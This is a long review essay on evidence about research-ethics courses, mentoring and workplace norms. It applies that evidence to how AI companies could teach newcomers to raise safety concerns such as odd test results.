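It is unclear how much weak study designs inflate these averages. Mumford writes that in the 2009 data the stronger designs typically produced larger effects, so better studies would make training look more effective. The 2022 team instead found signs that studies without a control group tend to overestimate gains, especially in knowledge. Results also depend on the test. No study in the 2022 sample found a significant effect on the Defining Issues Test, even where the same course had large effects on other measures. Tests that evaluators write specifically for RCR training tend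 to show larger gains. This may be because they are more sensitive to what a course teaches, or because students can score well by repeating its vocabulary.

### Choosing a design

Courses vary widely around these averages. In *Modeling the Instructional Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Education*, Watts, Mulhearn and colleagues (2017) fitted a statistical model to data from 235 RCR courses. Course features accounted for about 85% of the variation in effectiveness. That figure measures how well the model fits past courses, and predicting the effectiveness of a new one would be harder. Still, it suggests that anyone planning a course should focus more on what kind of training to run than on whether training works on average.

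#### Lectures, case discussion and personal involvement

All the meta-analyses favour concrete cases over abstract principles. The 2022 team also distinguished two ways of using a case. In a deliberative course, participants discuss what would be right. In a practical course, they also consider how they would handle the situation themselves, including the emotions and social pressures that get in the way.

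In a deliberative session, a group might debate whether the newcomer's odd test result, a few bad runs out of several hundred, justifies delaying a release. In a practical session, each participant might have to write the message to the travelling supervisor, then admit what would tempt them to put off sending it, such as fear of looking foolish or reluctance to make colleagues work through a weekend.

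Practical courses did better on both knowledge and judgement, and the advantage held when the team left out individual studies. The particular method seemed to matter less, since role play, coaching and an interactive novel could all work. Yet in a survey of 99 European teachers of research integrity, half considered case discussion the best approach. Discussion costs little, needs little preparation and gives people reasons they can use in unforeseen cases. But evidence from ethics training more broadly also suggests that it is less effective. Mulhearn, Steele and colleagues, in *Review of Instructional Approaches in Ethics Education*, sorted 330 ethics training programmes into types by their content and methods. Courses built on general discussion had an average effect of 0.31 and courses built on adherence to norms 0.37, both well below the more effective types.

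#### How much time to spend on rules

Earlier reviewers concluded that good courses explain the rules and stress why they matter. In the 2022 data, teaching and applying guidelines helped people acquire knowledge but did not improve their judgement, and courses that left guidelines out had the best results across all outcomes combined. The team suggested that people may resist conclusions they did not reach themselves, and may think less hard about a problem once someone has given them the answer. The finding fits the experiment with the ACM's code of ethics, which made no detectable difference to developers' decisions.

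An AI company has to teach the rules, since newcomers need to know where to send a report, but it can let them struggle with a case before they read the policy. The 2022 team suggested something similar, having learners apply guidelines to cases that are too complicated for the guidelines to settle. Judging by the pooled data, this is a reasonable guess, but it has not yet been tested.

#### A separate seminar or part of the job

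In both the 2009 and the 2017 meta-analyses, separate seminars had larger effects than ethics teaching embedded in other courses, probably because embedded teaching covers fewer topics in less time. In 2002, however, the National Academies argued that students should learn responsible conduct as part of their research education, because they considered it part of competent research.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the meta-analyses compared courses as universities ran them, without holding the hours equal. Seminar participants may score higher on tests simply because seminars are longer or better focused. Some evidence also supports moving the training into the workplace. In a randomised trial that brought ethics training into laboratories, lab members reported more than four months later that they discussed research ethics better and had a better sense of why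 it mattered to their work. However, they were rating their own laboratories, and may have wanted to believe that the time they spent on the training had helped.

#### Online or face to face

Online training costs less and can reach everyone. A 2017 meta-analysis of delivery formats, again with 66 studies and 10,069 participants, found that online teaching worked best when it covered only rules and compliance. Teaching people to think through a problem worked best face to face, and courses that combined the two formats had the largest effects overall.

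The 2022 team found no advantage for mixed formats, but few courses in its sample used one, so it could have missed a real benefit. A company could still reasonably teach the reporting rules online and use in-person sessions to practise decisions, mainly because the online half is cheap.

#### Other points of disagreement

| Choice | Meta-analyses up to 2017 | 2022 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2009: the best courses lasted more than nine hours. 2017: courses under eight hours averaged 0.61, courses of 16 hours or more 0.39. | Courses over five hours did better across all outcomes, but length made no difference to knowledge or judgement taken separately. |
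| Participants | Groups from a single field learned more. | No clear difference. |
| Repeated practice | More practice went with larger effects. | The number of cases made no difference. |
| Compulsory attendance | No advantage. | People in compulsory courses gained less knowledge. |

The contradictory findings on course length probably come from combining different outcomes. Facts are quick to teach and easy to test, so including many short courses that were judged on knowledge could make shorter training seem more effective. The result on compulsory attendance may be a selection effect, since people who choose a course are probably keener to learn.

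The 2022 results are also somewhat suspect, because the team picked its final statistical models from hundreds it had tried. The model for judgement explained 98% of the variation between studies, and with so few studies, a fit that good is probably partly due to chance. The finding in favour of practical courses is more reliable than the rest because it appeared for several outcomes.

### When ordinary courses do nothing, or harm

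Many of the evaluations in the 2009 meta-analysis concerned programmes with outside funding. These may have had unusually committed teachers, so the evaluations are weak evidence about courses that universities run every year because they have to. Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) set out to study those ordinary courses in *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research*. Between 2005 and 2007 they contacted more than 200 RCR instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed a test of ethical decisions, in which they read about a situation in their own field and chose among responses to a series of events.

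Their decisions did not improve. Mumford puts the overall effect at −0.08, so a random participant after the course would score higher than a random participant before it about 48% of the time. Decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, got worse.

The individual results are more worrying than the average. After the courses, participants were more aware of the situation and thought more about their own motives. But they were less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and they endorsed deception, retaliation and avoiding responsibility more often. Antes and colleagues suggest that the courses may have put too much emphasis on staying out of trouble, or left participants overconfident in their ability to handle problems and in their own goodness.

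A drop in help-seeking would be close to the worst result for a company that wants people to report concerns. The newcomer with the odd logs needs above all to show them to somebody. A course that left newcomers confident enough to settle the matter alone could do harm even if everything it taught were correct.

The study is too weak to show that RCR courses generally do harm. It had only about four participants per course and compared their scores before and after instruction, so fatigue or boredom during the second test could have lowered the later scores. But only a fifth of the instructors agreed to take part, and those who expected their courses to do badly had good reason to decline, which should, if anything, have made the results look better than those of a typical course.

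Results were quite different at Mumford's own university, the University of Oklahoma, which teaches about 600 students a year in a two-day programme led by trained senior doctoral students. Participants work through cases and role plays, and learn strategies such as questioning their first judgement and forecasting consequences. Effects on the four areas of the decision test ranged from 0.49 to 1.82, with an average of 0.91, and stayed high for five years as instructors changed. But Mumford's group developed both the course and the test, and the main evaluations compared scores before and after the course, with no untrained group for comparison. An independent trial could well find a smaller effect.

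### Whether the learning lasts

Most evaluators test people soon after the course, but a newcomer may have to use the training a year later. In one Oklahoma study, researchers asked doctoral students to think aloud about ethical problems six months after training, and compared them with untrained students and faculty. The trained students paid more attention to other people's perspectives and planned more for things going wrong, while the untrained students and the faculty relied more on their own experience and values. This is encouraging, although thinking aloud for a researcher is not the same as acting under pressure.

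*Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program* (2026) tests more directly whether training carries over into work, in three cohorts of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. The 109 students in the first cohort took an existing course on professional decisions, and the 195 in the next two took a version revised to be culturally inclusive. Students who took the revised version scored higher, but differences between the cohorts may explain part of the gap.

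The researchers then randomly assigned students in the later cohorts to either a control group or five months of follow-up. Each month, students in the follow-up group described a recent professional challenge, how they had handled it, and how they planned to use the course's strategies in future. The exercise made no difference to how much they reported using those strategies. Yet most of the 11 students interviewed thought it had made them more reflective and intentional, so a company that judged its training by a satisfaction survey would have kept the exercise.

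Students who had scored low before the course still showed gains six months after it. Part of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with unusually low scores to do better next time even without a course. If the gain is real, a course may help most the newcomers who start with the lowest scores, and an average across all students would understate how much it helps them.

### Test answers and conduct

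The main objection to all this evidence is that it consists of test answers. A student can pick "consult the supervisor" from a list of options and still say nothing when the supervisor is irritable and a deadline is close. Hicks adds that misconduct was still rising after more than 20 years of required instruction. That point is weaker than it sounds, because recorded misconduct can rise when universities look harder for it, and nobody knows what would have happened without the courses.

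Mumford, replying for the defenders, argues that serious misconduct is rare and that measuring it raises its own ethical problems, so evaluators use written simulations instead. Scores on the Oklahoma test are reliable and do not seem to depend on a wish to look good. People who score well tend to be less narcissistic and cynical, and to favour firmer action against ethical breaches. Institutional records, such as the number of misconduct cases, are more objective, but they can take years to show an effect and many other things influence them.

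Newcomers raise safety concerns too rarely for a company to judge a small course by counting reports. Suppose 5% of untrained newcomers raise a concern in their first year, and a very good course doubles that to 10%. The company would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on a test would take about 100 per group.

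Still, the reply explains why evidence about conduct is scarce without supplying any. Narcissism and cynicism are also self-reported on questionnaires. Mumford accepts that people who know a rule may not apply it, and that some of the other measures only allow inferences about actual conduct. A survey that relates scientists' training and mentoring to the misconduct they admit to comes a little closer to measuring conduct, but it too depends on what people are willing to say.

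Oklahoma did look at behaviour outside the classroom. After the programme began, the graduate dean received fewer "false" complaints of misconduct and heard about serious incidents sooner, and the people who reported those incidents were doctoral students who had taken the training. Of the results in the evaluations, this is the closest to the behaviour an AI company wants, but it is very hard to interpret. Mumford gives no counts and no comparison with another university. Since every student on a stipend takes the course, most student reporters would have taken it even if it had no influence on them. False complaints could have fallen because students had learned to recognise misconduct, or because unsure students had stopped coming forward. The second explanation would be bad for safety reporting, because a company needs to hear about doubtful cases early.

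Better evidence that teaching can change behaviour comes from classes on animal ethics. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the second a direct replication of the first, in which students who took these classes ate less meat at a local restaurant. The trials show that ethics classes can affect what people do. But students can easily change what they choose for lunch, while reporting a concern can mean contradicting a manager or holding up a colleague's work.

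### What carries over to company staff

The National Academies returned to the subject in *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) and called RCR education equally important in industry, government and universities. But the measured results of ethics training are less encouraging in business than in science. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (2009) pooled 25 programmes and found that they had minimal impact. Medeiros, Watts and colleagues note in *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* that the guidelines requiring such teaching are vague about what to teach, how and where. An AI company that adds a safety module to onboarding because a law or voluntary code suggests it would start with similarly vague guidance.

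Formal training might work better or worse for company staff than for doctoral students. Staff may discount a course on reporting problems if the problems they would report are those of the employer giving the course. But a company can teach from its own test logs and past incidents and show people the actual form they would use, which few universities could do for a mixed class of biologists and engineers. It could also copy Oklahoma in choosing teachers who are only a few years ahead of the class, although nobody seems to have tested how much this contributes.

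The advantage of practising a decision over hearing about it is the finding most likely to transfer, because it does not depend on the subject matter. The size of the effect is much less likely to transfer. An effect of 0.4 on a university test gives no basis for predicting how many more concerns a team of AI researchers will raise. A company with enough new staff could measure the effect by giving a randomly chosen half of each intake the course in the first week and the other half three months later. It should check whether people ask for help more or less often after the course, since that is where the ordinary RCR courses went wrong.

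The behavior people see at work may also limit what a course can do. On Mumford's decision test, researchers who saw more unethical practice in their daily work made worse choices, and those whose professors behaved more ethically made better ones. These are only correlations, but such an influence is plausible because a newcomer spends perhaps two days in a classroom and then goes back to work for a supervisor.

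## Learning from a mentor

In mentoring, a senior researcher guides a junior one through shared work over an extended period. A newcomer's supervisor may do this, for example by going through unusual logs with them line by line, or may only handle administrative tasks such as approving holidays. Studies of scientists suggest that mentors can influence juniors for better or worse, depending partly on what they talk about.

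### Mentoring and admitted misbehaviour

*What Do Mentoring and Training ... Have to Do with Scientists' Misbehavior?* (Anderson, Horn and colleagues, 2007) is the most direct comparison of mentoring with formal training. It relates the training and mentoring that scientists had received to the misbehaviour they admitted. The data come from the same 2002 survey that showed the gap between the norms scientists profess and the behaviour they see around them. The questionnaire went to 4,160 early-career and 3,600 mid-career researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, of whom 1,479 and 1,768 responded (adjusted response rates of 43% and 52%).

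The team sorted misbehaviour into eight categories, including problems with data, misuse of funds, breaches of policy and cutting corners. It also distinguished mentoring on ethics, research, personal matters, finances and professional survival. Survival mentoring is advice on how to compete and get ahead, such as how to publish before a rival group.

Among early-career scientists, mentoring on ethics, research and personal matters was associated with lower odds of misbehaviour, while mentoring on finance and survival was associated with higher odds. Those who had received formal ethics training admitted to more problems with data than those who had not.

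For mid-career scientists, the results favour training over mentoring. Those who had received ethics teaching both in separate sessions and as part of other instruction had lower odds of breaching policy, misusing funds and cutting corners. Ethics mentoring was associated only with lower odds of breaching policy. A company that mostly hires experienced researchers could therefore use the same study to argue for courses.

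A news report on the study, Lab Online's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007), presented the early-career result as cause and effect. The survey cannot support that claim, because the scientists answered only once and reported their own training and behaviour. Training may have made people quicker to recognise sloppy data handling and admit to it. Ambitious people may both seek out survival advice and cut corners, whatever their mentors tell them. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for gender, field and type of degree, but not for what people were like before they met their mentors.

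Chance may also have played a part. Five kinds of mentoring and eight kinds of misbehaviour give 40 comparisons at each career stage. About two would reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance even if mentoring had no effect.

Differences in how honestly scientists answer surveys can't easily explain, on their own, why ethics mentoring and survival mentoring had opposite associations with admitted misbehaviour. If scientists with attentive mentors were simply more honest in surveys, every kind of mentoring should have gone with more admitted misbehaviour. Differences in ambition might explain the opposite associations, however.

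### A larger survey with smaller effects

A Dutch national survey later measured two of these kinds of mentoring, on responsible research and on survival. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 6,813 academics about 11 questionable practices, such as citing selectively or keeping poor notes. The response rate was about 21% at the institutions where the team could calculate it.

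The effects were in the same direction as in the American survey but were tiny. On a seven-point scale of questionable practices, scientists scored 0.04 points higher for each standard deviation of survival mentoring and 0.02 points lower for each standard deviation of responsible mentoring. Pressure to publish had a larger effect, at 0.10 points. Neither kind of mentoring had a clear relationship with fabricating or falsifying results.

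Mentoring looked more useful when the researchers studied good practices, such as correcting published errors and keeping a full record of decisions. In *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands* (2022), Gopalakrishna, Wicherts and colleagues found that responsible mentoring had the largest positive association with these practices of all the factors they measured. The difference was still small, at 0.15 points on a seven-point scale per standard deviation. Pressure to win funding had almost as large an association, at 0.14, which surprised the researchers and shows how hard such associations are to interpret.

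If the difference between the two results is real, mentors may be better at getting juniors to do something worthwhile than at stopping them from doing something wrong. That would be good news for safety norms, because reporting an odd test result takes extra effort and some skill, which makes it more like keeping full records than refraining from fraud.

### Whether juniors copy what supervisors do

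Most of this research relies on surveys of perceptions. *The Mentor's Role in Fostering Research Integrity Standards Among New Generations of Researchers* (Pizzolato and Dierickx, 2023) reviewed 35 empirical studies, about two-thirds of which used surveys. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* (Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand, 2023) instead examined 2,062 published papers by 211 doctoral candidates at four Dutch university medical centres and their main supervisors. It excluded any paper by a supervisor that the candidate had co-written, so that no paper counted for both people.

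The odds that a candidate's paper came with open data were 2.2 times as high if the supervisor had shared the data behind at least one paper. That figure relied on software that detects data-sharing statements. When the researchers checked by hand that the data were available, the ratio rose to 4.6 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 11.4). If 3% of papers by candidates with non-sharing supervisors came with data, a ratio of 4.6 would mean about 12% for candidates whose supervisors shared. The estimate is imprecise because only 34 of the candidates' papers passed the check.

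Supervisors seemed to matter less for open-access publishing, which makes papers free to read. The odds ratio of 2.0 fell to 1.6 and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for differences between institutions. The main Dutch research funder requires open access and universities have deals with publishers, so 83% of the papers were already open. A supervisor's example may add little where rules and money already lead most researchers to follow a practice. Data sharing was much rarer and depended more on individual choice, as does reporting a doubtful test result at an AI company.

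The study measures real behaviour, the highest level of outcome, but it doesn't show that candidates learned it. Supervisors often co-write their candidates' thesis papers and may decide for themselves whether to share the data. Candidates and supervisors also tend to work in the same subfield, and a geneticist can usually share data more easily than a clinician with patient records. Haven and colleagues add that candidates may influence their supervisors too. Following candidates into their next job would be a better test, because their old supervisors would no longer be involved in the decision to share data.

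### Mentors in misconduct cases

Wright, Titus and Cornelison (2008), in *Mentoring and Research Misconduct*, studied trainees who had already committed misconduct. They read the files of closed cases at the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the US agency that oversees investigations of misconduct in government-funded health research. *Scientists Who Cheated Had Mentors Who Failed to Supervise Them* (Brainard, 2008) reports that the study covered 45 trainees, 33 of them postdoctoral researchers, out of 158 cases that ORI completed between 1990 and 2004.

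Almost three-quarters of the mentors had not reviewed the trainee's source data, and two-thirds had not set standards for practices such as keeping laboratory notebooks. Mentors who neglected one of these tasks tended to neglect the other. More than half of the trainees described stress in their confessions, but the files contained no convincing evidence that the mentors had caused it.

Wright, Titus and Cornelison acknowledge that their study had no comparison group, and perhaps most mentors of honest trainees don't look at raw data either. *Graduate Socialization in the Responsible Conduct of Research* (Fisher, Fried and Feldman, 2009), a survey of psychology doctoral students, provides a very rough comparison. In it, 66% of students said their mentor monitored data collection to make sure the records were accurate. About a third therefore had mentors who did not, compared with three-quarters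 in the misconduct files. The difference fits the idea that checking data helps, but the students were rating their own mentors while the investigators were searching files for failures, so the two figures measure different things.

Even a fair comparison could not show whether mentors who look at raw data every week prevent fabrication or catch it early and deal with it before it becomes a federal case, because few such mentors would appear in the files either way.

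Good mentoring does not always prevent misconduct. In *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices*, eight of the 20 officers who gave a rating said that the person responsible for the misconduct had received adequate mentoring in responsible research.

Donald Kornfeld, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, firmly favoured mentoring. He reviewed 146 Office of Research Integrity (ORI) cases from 1992 to 2003, according to Retraction Watch's *How can institutions prevent scientific misconduct?* (2012). ORI's *Has RCR training worked* reports that he judged that surveys had not shown courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) to change behaviour, and that he recommended policies to improve mentoring instead. But the weak results of courses don't show that mentoring works, and a university that followed his advice would be replacing courses with a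 method that researchers have tested even less.

### Explaining and setting an example

Fisher and colleagues also compared several ways of learning in their sample of 968 current and recent psychology students. They asked the students how well prepared they felt to do research responsibly, and tested what predicted the answers. With the other factors held constant, students who received one standard deviation more explicit instruction from a mentor felt, on average, 0.26 standard deviations better prepared. The figure for a mentor's example was 0.12. Having taken an ethics course was not significantly associated with feeling prepared. The department's policies and support had the strongest association, at 0.49, which suggests that the wider group has an influence.

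These figures describe how students felt, and 94% felt well prepared. Students who are happy in a department may rate everything about it highly. Fisher and colleagues themselves list naivety and the wish to look good among the possible explanations.

Even so, the results count somewhat against the popular idea that juniors learn from what mentors do and ignore what they say. Almost all the students (96%) believed their mentor did research ethically, but only 67% said the mentor started conversations about ethics. A junior researcher can't learn much from a good decision that a mentor never mentions, such as delaying a release because of a strange result.

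### What a mentor can pass on

Some of what mentors know is hard to explain because they don't realise they know it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this in *The TEA Set* (1974), which follows British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded with published descriptions alone. Every laboratory that got a laser working had been in touch with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

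The length of one electrical lead in the laser turned out to matter. At first nobody knew this, so nobody could have put it in the instructions, but builders could still get the length right by copying the layout of a working laser. This is a pure case of tacit knowledge, since neither the teacher nor the learner knew it was being passed on.

Sharon Traweek's *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988) describes how people pass on values as well as technique. Traweek, an anthropologist, spent long periods among particle physicists in California and Japan. Students learned the official version of physics from textbooks. Once they joined research groups, they also heard senior physicists' stories and gossip about which results to trust and whose work was careless, and from these they learned what their seniors admired.

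In an AI team, judging how odd a result must be before it deserves attention may involve the same kind of knowledge. Suppose the travelling supervisor reads the newcomer's message, asks for the raw logs of the bad runs, suggests repeating the test with logging on a separate machine, and forwards the message to the person in charge of the release. The newcomer learns that an unexplained result is worth an afternoon's work and that a short, uncertain message is acceptable. The policy could state that staff should report concerns, but it would be hard to specify how sure they need to be first.

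Newcomers pick up bad habits in the same way. If the supervisor replies that the test is always unreliable and to rerun it until it passes, the newcomer learns that too, from someone who seems to know the job. A laser builder who had copied the wrong detail soon found out when the laser didn't work, but a newcomer who learns to dismiss odd results may go for years without any sign that this was a mistake, because most odd results are harmless.

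Ned Feder and Walter Stewart, two former government scientists who campaigned against misconduct in the 1980s, criticized calls for better mentoring. In a letter that Brainard quotes, they argued that junior scientists can see how some leaders profit from "calculated, cautious dishonesty", and that no amount of tutoring or stricter supervision would fix this. Cossins's *Men Cheat More Often* reports on a study in which faculty and other senior researchers accounted for most findings of misconduct in the life sciences. Telling senior researchers who commit misconduct to spend more time with their juniors could make matters worse.

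A course may help newcomers notice when a mentor sets a bad example. *Post Graduate Students' Experiences with Research Ethics* describes a study in which graduate students with more ethics training thought less of the ethics of senior researchers, including supervisors. The students may have become better at spotting lapses, or only more suspicious. A company that trains its newcomers but not their supervisors can expect some of the same disillusionment.

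### Fellowships in AI safety

Many people now enter AI safety through a short apprenticeship. In the MATS Research fellowship, newcomers work on a research project with an established researcher as their mentor. AI companies such as Anthropic run their own fellowships. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field about the people they need. The resulting write-up helps explain what fellowships do, though it is a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

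Interviewees described a shortage of mentors. Many talented juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can guide only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who need little supervision. They also trust their own experience of working with someone, or a reference from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

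A fellowship lets research teams watch a candidate for longer than an interview would. Some interviewees found even three-month projects too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but produce somewhat less research. A four-week trial might identify candidates who already have good habits, but it would leave little time to teach those habits to the others.

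#### Teaching norms or selecting for them

Fellowships select people at several points. Applicants decide they care enough about AI safety to apply, programmes choose among them, and employers then choose among the fellows. If former fellows later raise more concerns than their colleagues, any of these choices, or what they learned from a mentor, could explain it.

Career outcomes don't establish whether mentoring spreads safety norms. Suppose a programme accepts 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of those accepted later work in AI safety. Perhaps 35 of them would have found such work anyway, since they were keen and able enough to be selected. Then the programme added five careers to the field. Even those five wouldn't show that it passed on safety norms, because a person can work on AI safety for years without ever telling a manager that a test result looks wrong.

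A programme could find out more by choosing at random among applicants close to the cut-off, then asking those it accepted and those it rejected, a year or two later, what they had done when they ran into a problem. It could also assign each fellow a mentor at random from a short list of suitable ones, to separate the influence of individual mentors. If fellows of the same mentor then handled doubtful results in similar ways, and still did so in later jobs, the mentor probably taught them something.

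#### The mentor as referee

Several organisations told MATS Research that they would like mentors to write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. The examples don't include willingness to raise a problem, though a programme could easily add it.

References also give mentors a lot of power. A fellow might have to criticise the project of a mentor whose recommendation could decide the fellow's career. A fellow who finds a flaw in the mentor's favourite result two weeks before the fellowship ends has a reason to keep quiet. Doctoral students face the same difficulty, but they usually have years to build other references.

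#### When AI agents do the junior work

AI may also be removing some of the work that mentors and juniors used to share. Interviewees expected demand to fall within two to five years for junior staff who mainly carry out technical tasks, and they expected judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. Some teams at leading companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years and they were moving towards agents that build entire features without help.

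According to the interviewees, senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when AI-written code is poorly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically. This is a problem for apprenticeship, since people usually develop such judgement by doing the routine work themselves and having somebody correct it.

How this will affect safety norms is guesswork. If an agent runs the tests and summarises the logs, a newcomer may never see the strange runs, and the supervisor loses a natural occasion to explain why they matter. But the two could use the time saved to go through the agent's doubtful cases together. That will happen only if someone plans for it, because a busy supervisor can now get the summary without involving the newcomer.

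### Choosing and supporting mentors

#### Workload

A mentor needs time above all. In the Dutch survey, 15% of academics admitted to often supervising or mentoring junior colleagues insufficiently, rising to 17% among associate and full professors. *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours* reports that researchers in Amsterdam ranked insufficient supervision among the most damaging kinds of misbehaviour in every field. Yet it seems to carry little penalty. Nature's *Make mentorship matter* (2012) describes a survey in which respondents disapproved of academics who took on more graduate students than they could handle, but did not think such academics necessarily deserved punishment.

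A company can limit how many newcomers each mentor takes on and count the mentoring hours as part of the mentor's job. No study shows what the limit should be. The cell biologist Frederick Grinnell told Brainard that he talked regularly with the five trainees and workers in his laboratory about their data. He thought formal spot checks, which Wright, Titus and Cornelison recommend, would be expensive and unnecessary, because anyone inventing results would have to keep their story consistent through all those conversations. An AI team could combine regular conversation with spot checks by reading a few raw test logs together each week, which wouldn't single anyone out for suspicion.

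#### Training the mentors

Many mentors have had little preparation. Brainard mentions a survey of 2,000 laboratory directors, published in 2003, in which only 33% said a mentor had prepared them very well for the role. All the supervisors Pizzolato and Dierickx (2022) interviewed for *Research Integrity Supervision Practices and Institutional Support* agreed that institutions were important in supporting their supervision.

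It is much less clear what that support should consist of. Lacey, Haven and colleagues (2025) write in *A roadmap to good practice for training supervisors and leadership* that little is known about which kinds of training work best. *Evaluating supervision and research leadership in promoting responsible research*, an editorial, reports that they nevertheless conclude that training should be compulsory and that institutions should build it into their criteria for promotion. Compulsory attendance did not improve the results of ethics courses for juniors, so the link with promotion may be the more useful part of the proposal. Until there is better evidence, a company could start with the tasks that mentors in the misconduct files neglected, and ask each mentor to look at raw results and explain what counts as good work.

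#### Matching

Teams usually match newcomers with mentors by research topic or by who has time. The Dutch data on open science suggest also considering how potential mentors behave. Someone who openly reports their own failed tests is probably a better choice than a more brilliant colleague who hides them. Newcomers also need career advice, and the American findings on survival mentoring are too weak to justify discouraging it, but a mentor who talks about nothing else is a bad sign.

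Seniority does not guarantee good practice. In *Reverse mentoring to enhance research integrity climate* (2022), Pizzolato and Dierickx propose that juniors mentor their seniors when senior academics fail to pass on responsible practices. This might suit AI teams, where a recent graduate may know a new testing tool better than the head of the group. It would also give the senior person practice in listening to a junior colleague.

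#### A second mentor

A second mentor from another team would make a newcomer less dependent on one person. The second mentor should have no stake in the team's release and no say in the newcomer's next promotion. They could tell the newcomer if the first mentor's habits are unusual, and could write a reference if the newcomer and the first mentor fall out. The arrangement takes up more of senior staff's scarce time, and nobody seems to have tested whether it leads juniors to raise more concerns. But even half an hour a month might be enough for the newcomer to get to know the second mentor. Then, if the newcomer had a concern ten days before a release and their supervisor was away, they would have someone to show the logs to.

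## Learning from colleagues and the team's routines

Researchers pick up safety habits from casual remarks, such as a colleague telling a newcomer that a test always gives odd results, even when the speaker isn't trying to teach anything. Crevensten (1995), in *Research Safety in Laboratories*, interviewed researchers about how they handled chemicals. Formal guidelines influenced what they did, but so did their co-workers' example, their supervisor's attitude, how often they used the chemical and how willing they were to take risks.

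In *The Contrary Research Environment*, Anderson uses focus groups, interviews and a national survey to argue that ethics training affects misbehaviour far less than what scientists see around them, such as fierce competition and colleagues who break the norms. Selection effects could explain part of this difference, so studies that followed researchers at work are a useful check.

### A habit that spread through the plumbing

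Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, describe how a safety habit passed between colleagues at an American university they call Eastern. They and a team of ethnographers spent six years watching Eastern try to make more than 500 laboratories comply with safety and environmental rules. In 1999, federal inspectors had recorded over 3,000 violations there in five days. Both sides regarded all but one as minor, and Eastern had no history of spills or leaks. The main failing was that inspectors couldn't tell who was responsible for what. Eastern agreed to build a management system and hired coordinators to inspect laboratories and help scientists follow the rules.

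The coordinators soon had to find out what scientists could pour down the drain. Some were pouring chemical waste into small sinks because they believed a system in the basement would purify it. One old building used to have such a system, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks that neutralised acids, but renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. Safety specialists had let scientists pour more down the drain in buildings that treated the waste, without explaining why. Scientists who moved to another building therefore kept the habit, and older scientists taught it to younger ones when showing them around.

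The habit had been correct in one place, but the reason for it got lost. The same thing could easily happen in an AI team. Perhaps the newcomer's test did give false alarms two years ago because of a bug in a logging tool, and people kept calling the test unreliable after the team replaced the tool. The colleague at the next desk may never have known the reason, so the newcomer should ask what causes the odd results and when somebody last checked.

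The coordinators' checklist asked whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use" but didn't define "appropriately" or "not in use", and the specialists mostly ignored the coordinators. So the coordinators compared notes every week and questioned anyone who might know something, including scientists, facilities staff and one coordinator's spouse. Eventually, Eastern put stickers above laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory. The coordinators agreed, but they preferred an imperfect rule that people could use.

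Huising and Silbey conclude that practice never fully matches the rules, and that good safety staff keep the gap small by understanding how people work. Eastern's managers were unusually committed and spent freely, so a less willing organisation would probably find this harder.

### Who can ignore a safety inspector

In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, was transferring a chemical that catches fire in air when it spilled and set fire to her sweater. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) reports that university inspectors had told the professor who ran the laboratory two months earlier that its members were not wearing coats. Nobody fixed the problem, and the safety staff did not follow it up. Prosecutors brought felony charges against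 the professor and the university, and both cases ended without a conviction.

Basbug and colleagues studied how laboratory heads respond to such warnings. They analysed inspections of 236 laboratories at one university between 2006 and 2010, which recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year. The violations ranged from untidy benches to mishandled chemical waste. Laboratories whose heads had tenure (a permanent post) had about 2.9 more violations than the others, after adjustment for laboratory size, publications and other factors.

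Funding may matter more than tenure. When the researchers added research funding to the analysis, tenure no longer made a clear difference, while twice as much funding was associated with roughly half a violation more per year. They found only weak evidence that violations rose within the same laboratory as its funding grew. Better-funded laboratories may also do more hazardous work, which counts of publications and staff would only partly capture.

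In 105 interviews, safety staff described heads who considered the rules irrelevant, were preoccupied with budgets and left safety to others. These accounts come from people the heads had ignored, but they match the inspection records. The equivalent at an AI company might be a researcher whose models bring in much of the revenue. A newcomer on the team who sees that researcher ignore a few emails from safety staff may learn that replying is unnecessary.

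Companies do not necessarily have weaker safety norms than universities. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* cites a survey of 991 university, 133 government and 120 industry researchers, in which university researchers were the least likely to wear protective equipment. Wearing protective equipment is easier to enforce than AI safety norms, though, because a manager can see who isn't wearing goggles.

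### Everyday misbehaviour and unfair treatment

De Vries, Anderson and Martinson, who ran the survey on scientists' norms, also held six focus groups with 51 researchers to find out what scientists worry about. *Scientists say rules and pressures to produce lead to everyday misbehaviors* (2006) reports that the scientists talked less about fraud than about four everyday problems: what to do with doubtful data, which rules to take seriously, how colleagues treat each other, and the pressure to produce. In one case, a company refused to fund a professor's radiation study if it included a particular control group. The professor had to choose between doing the study properly and having something to publish before a decision on tenure.

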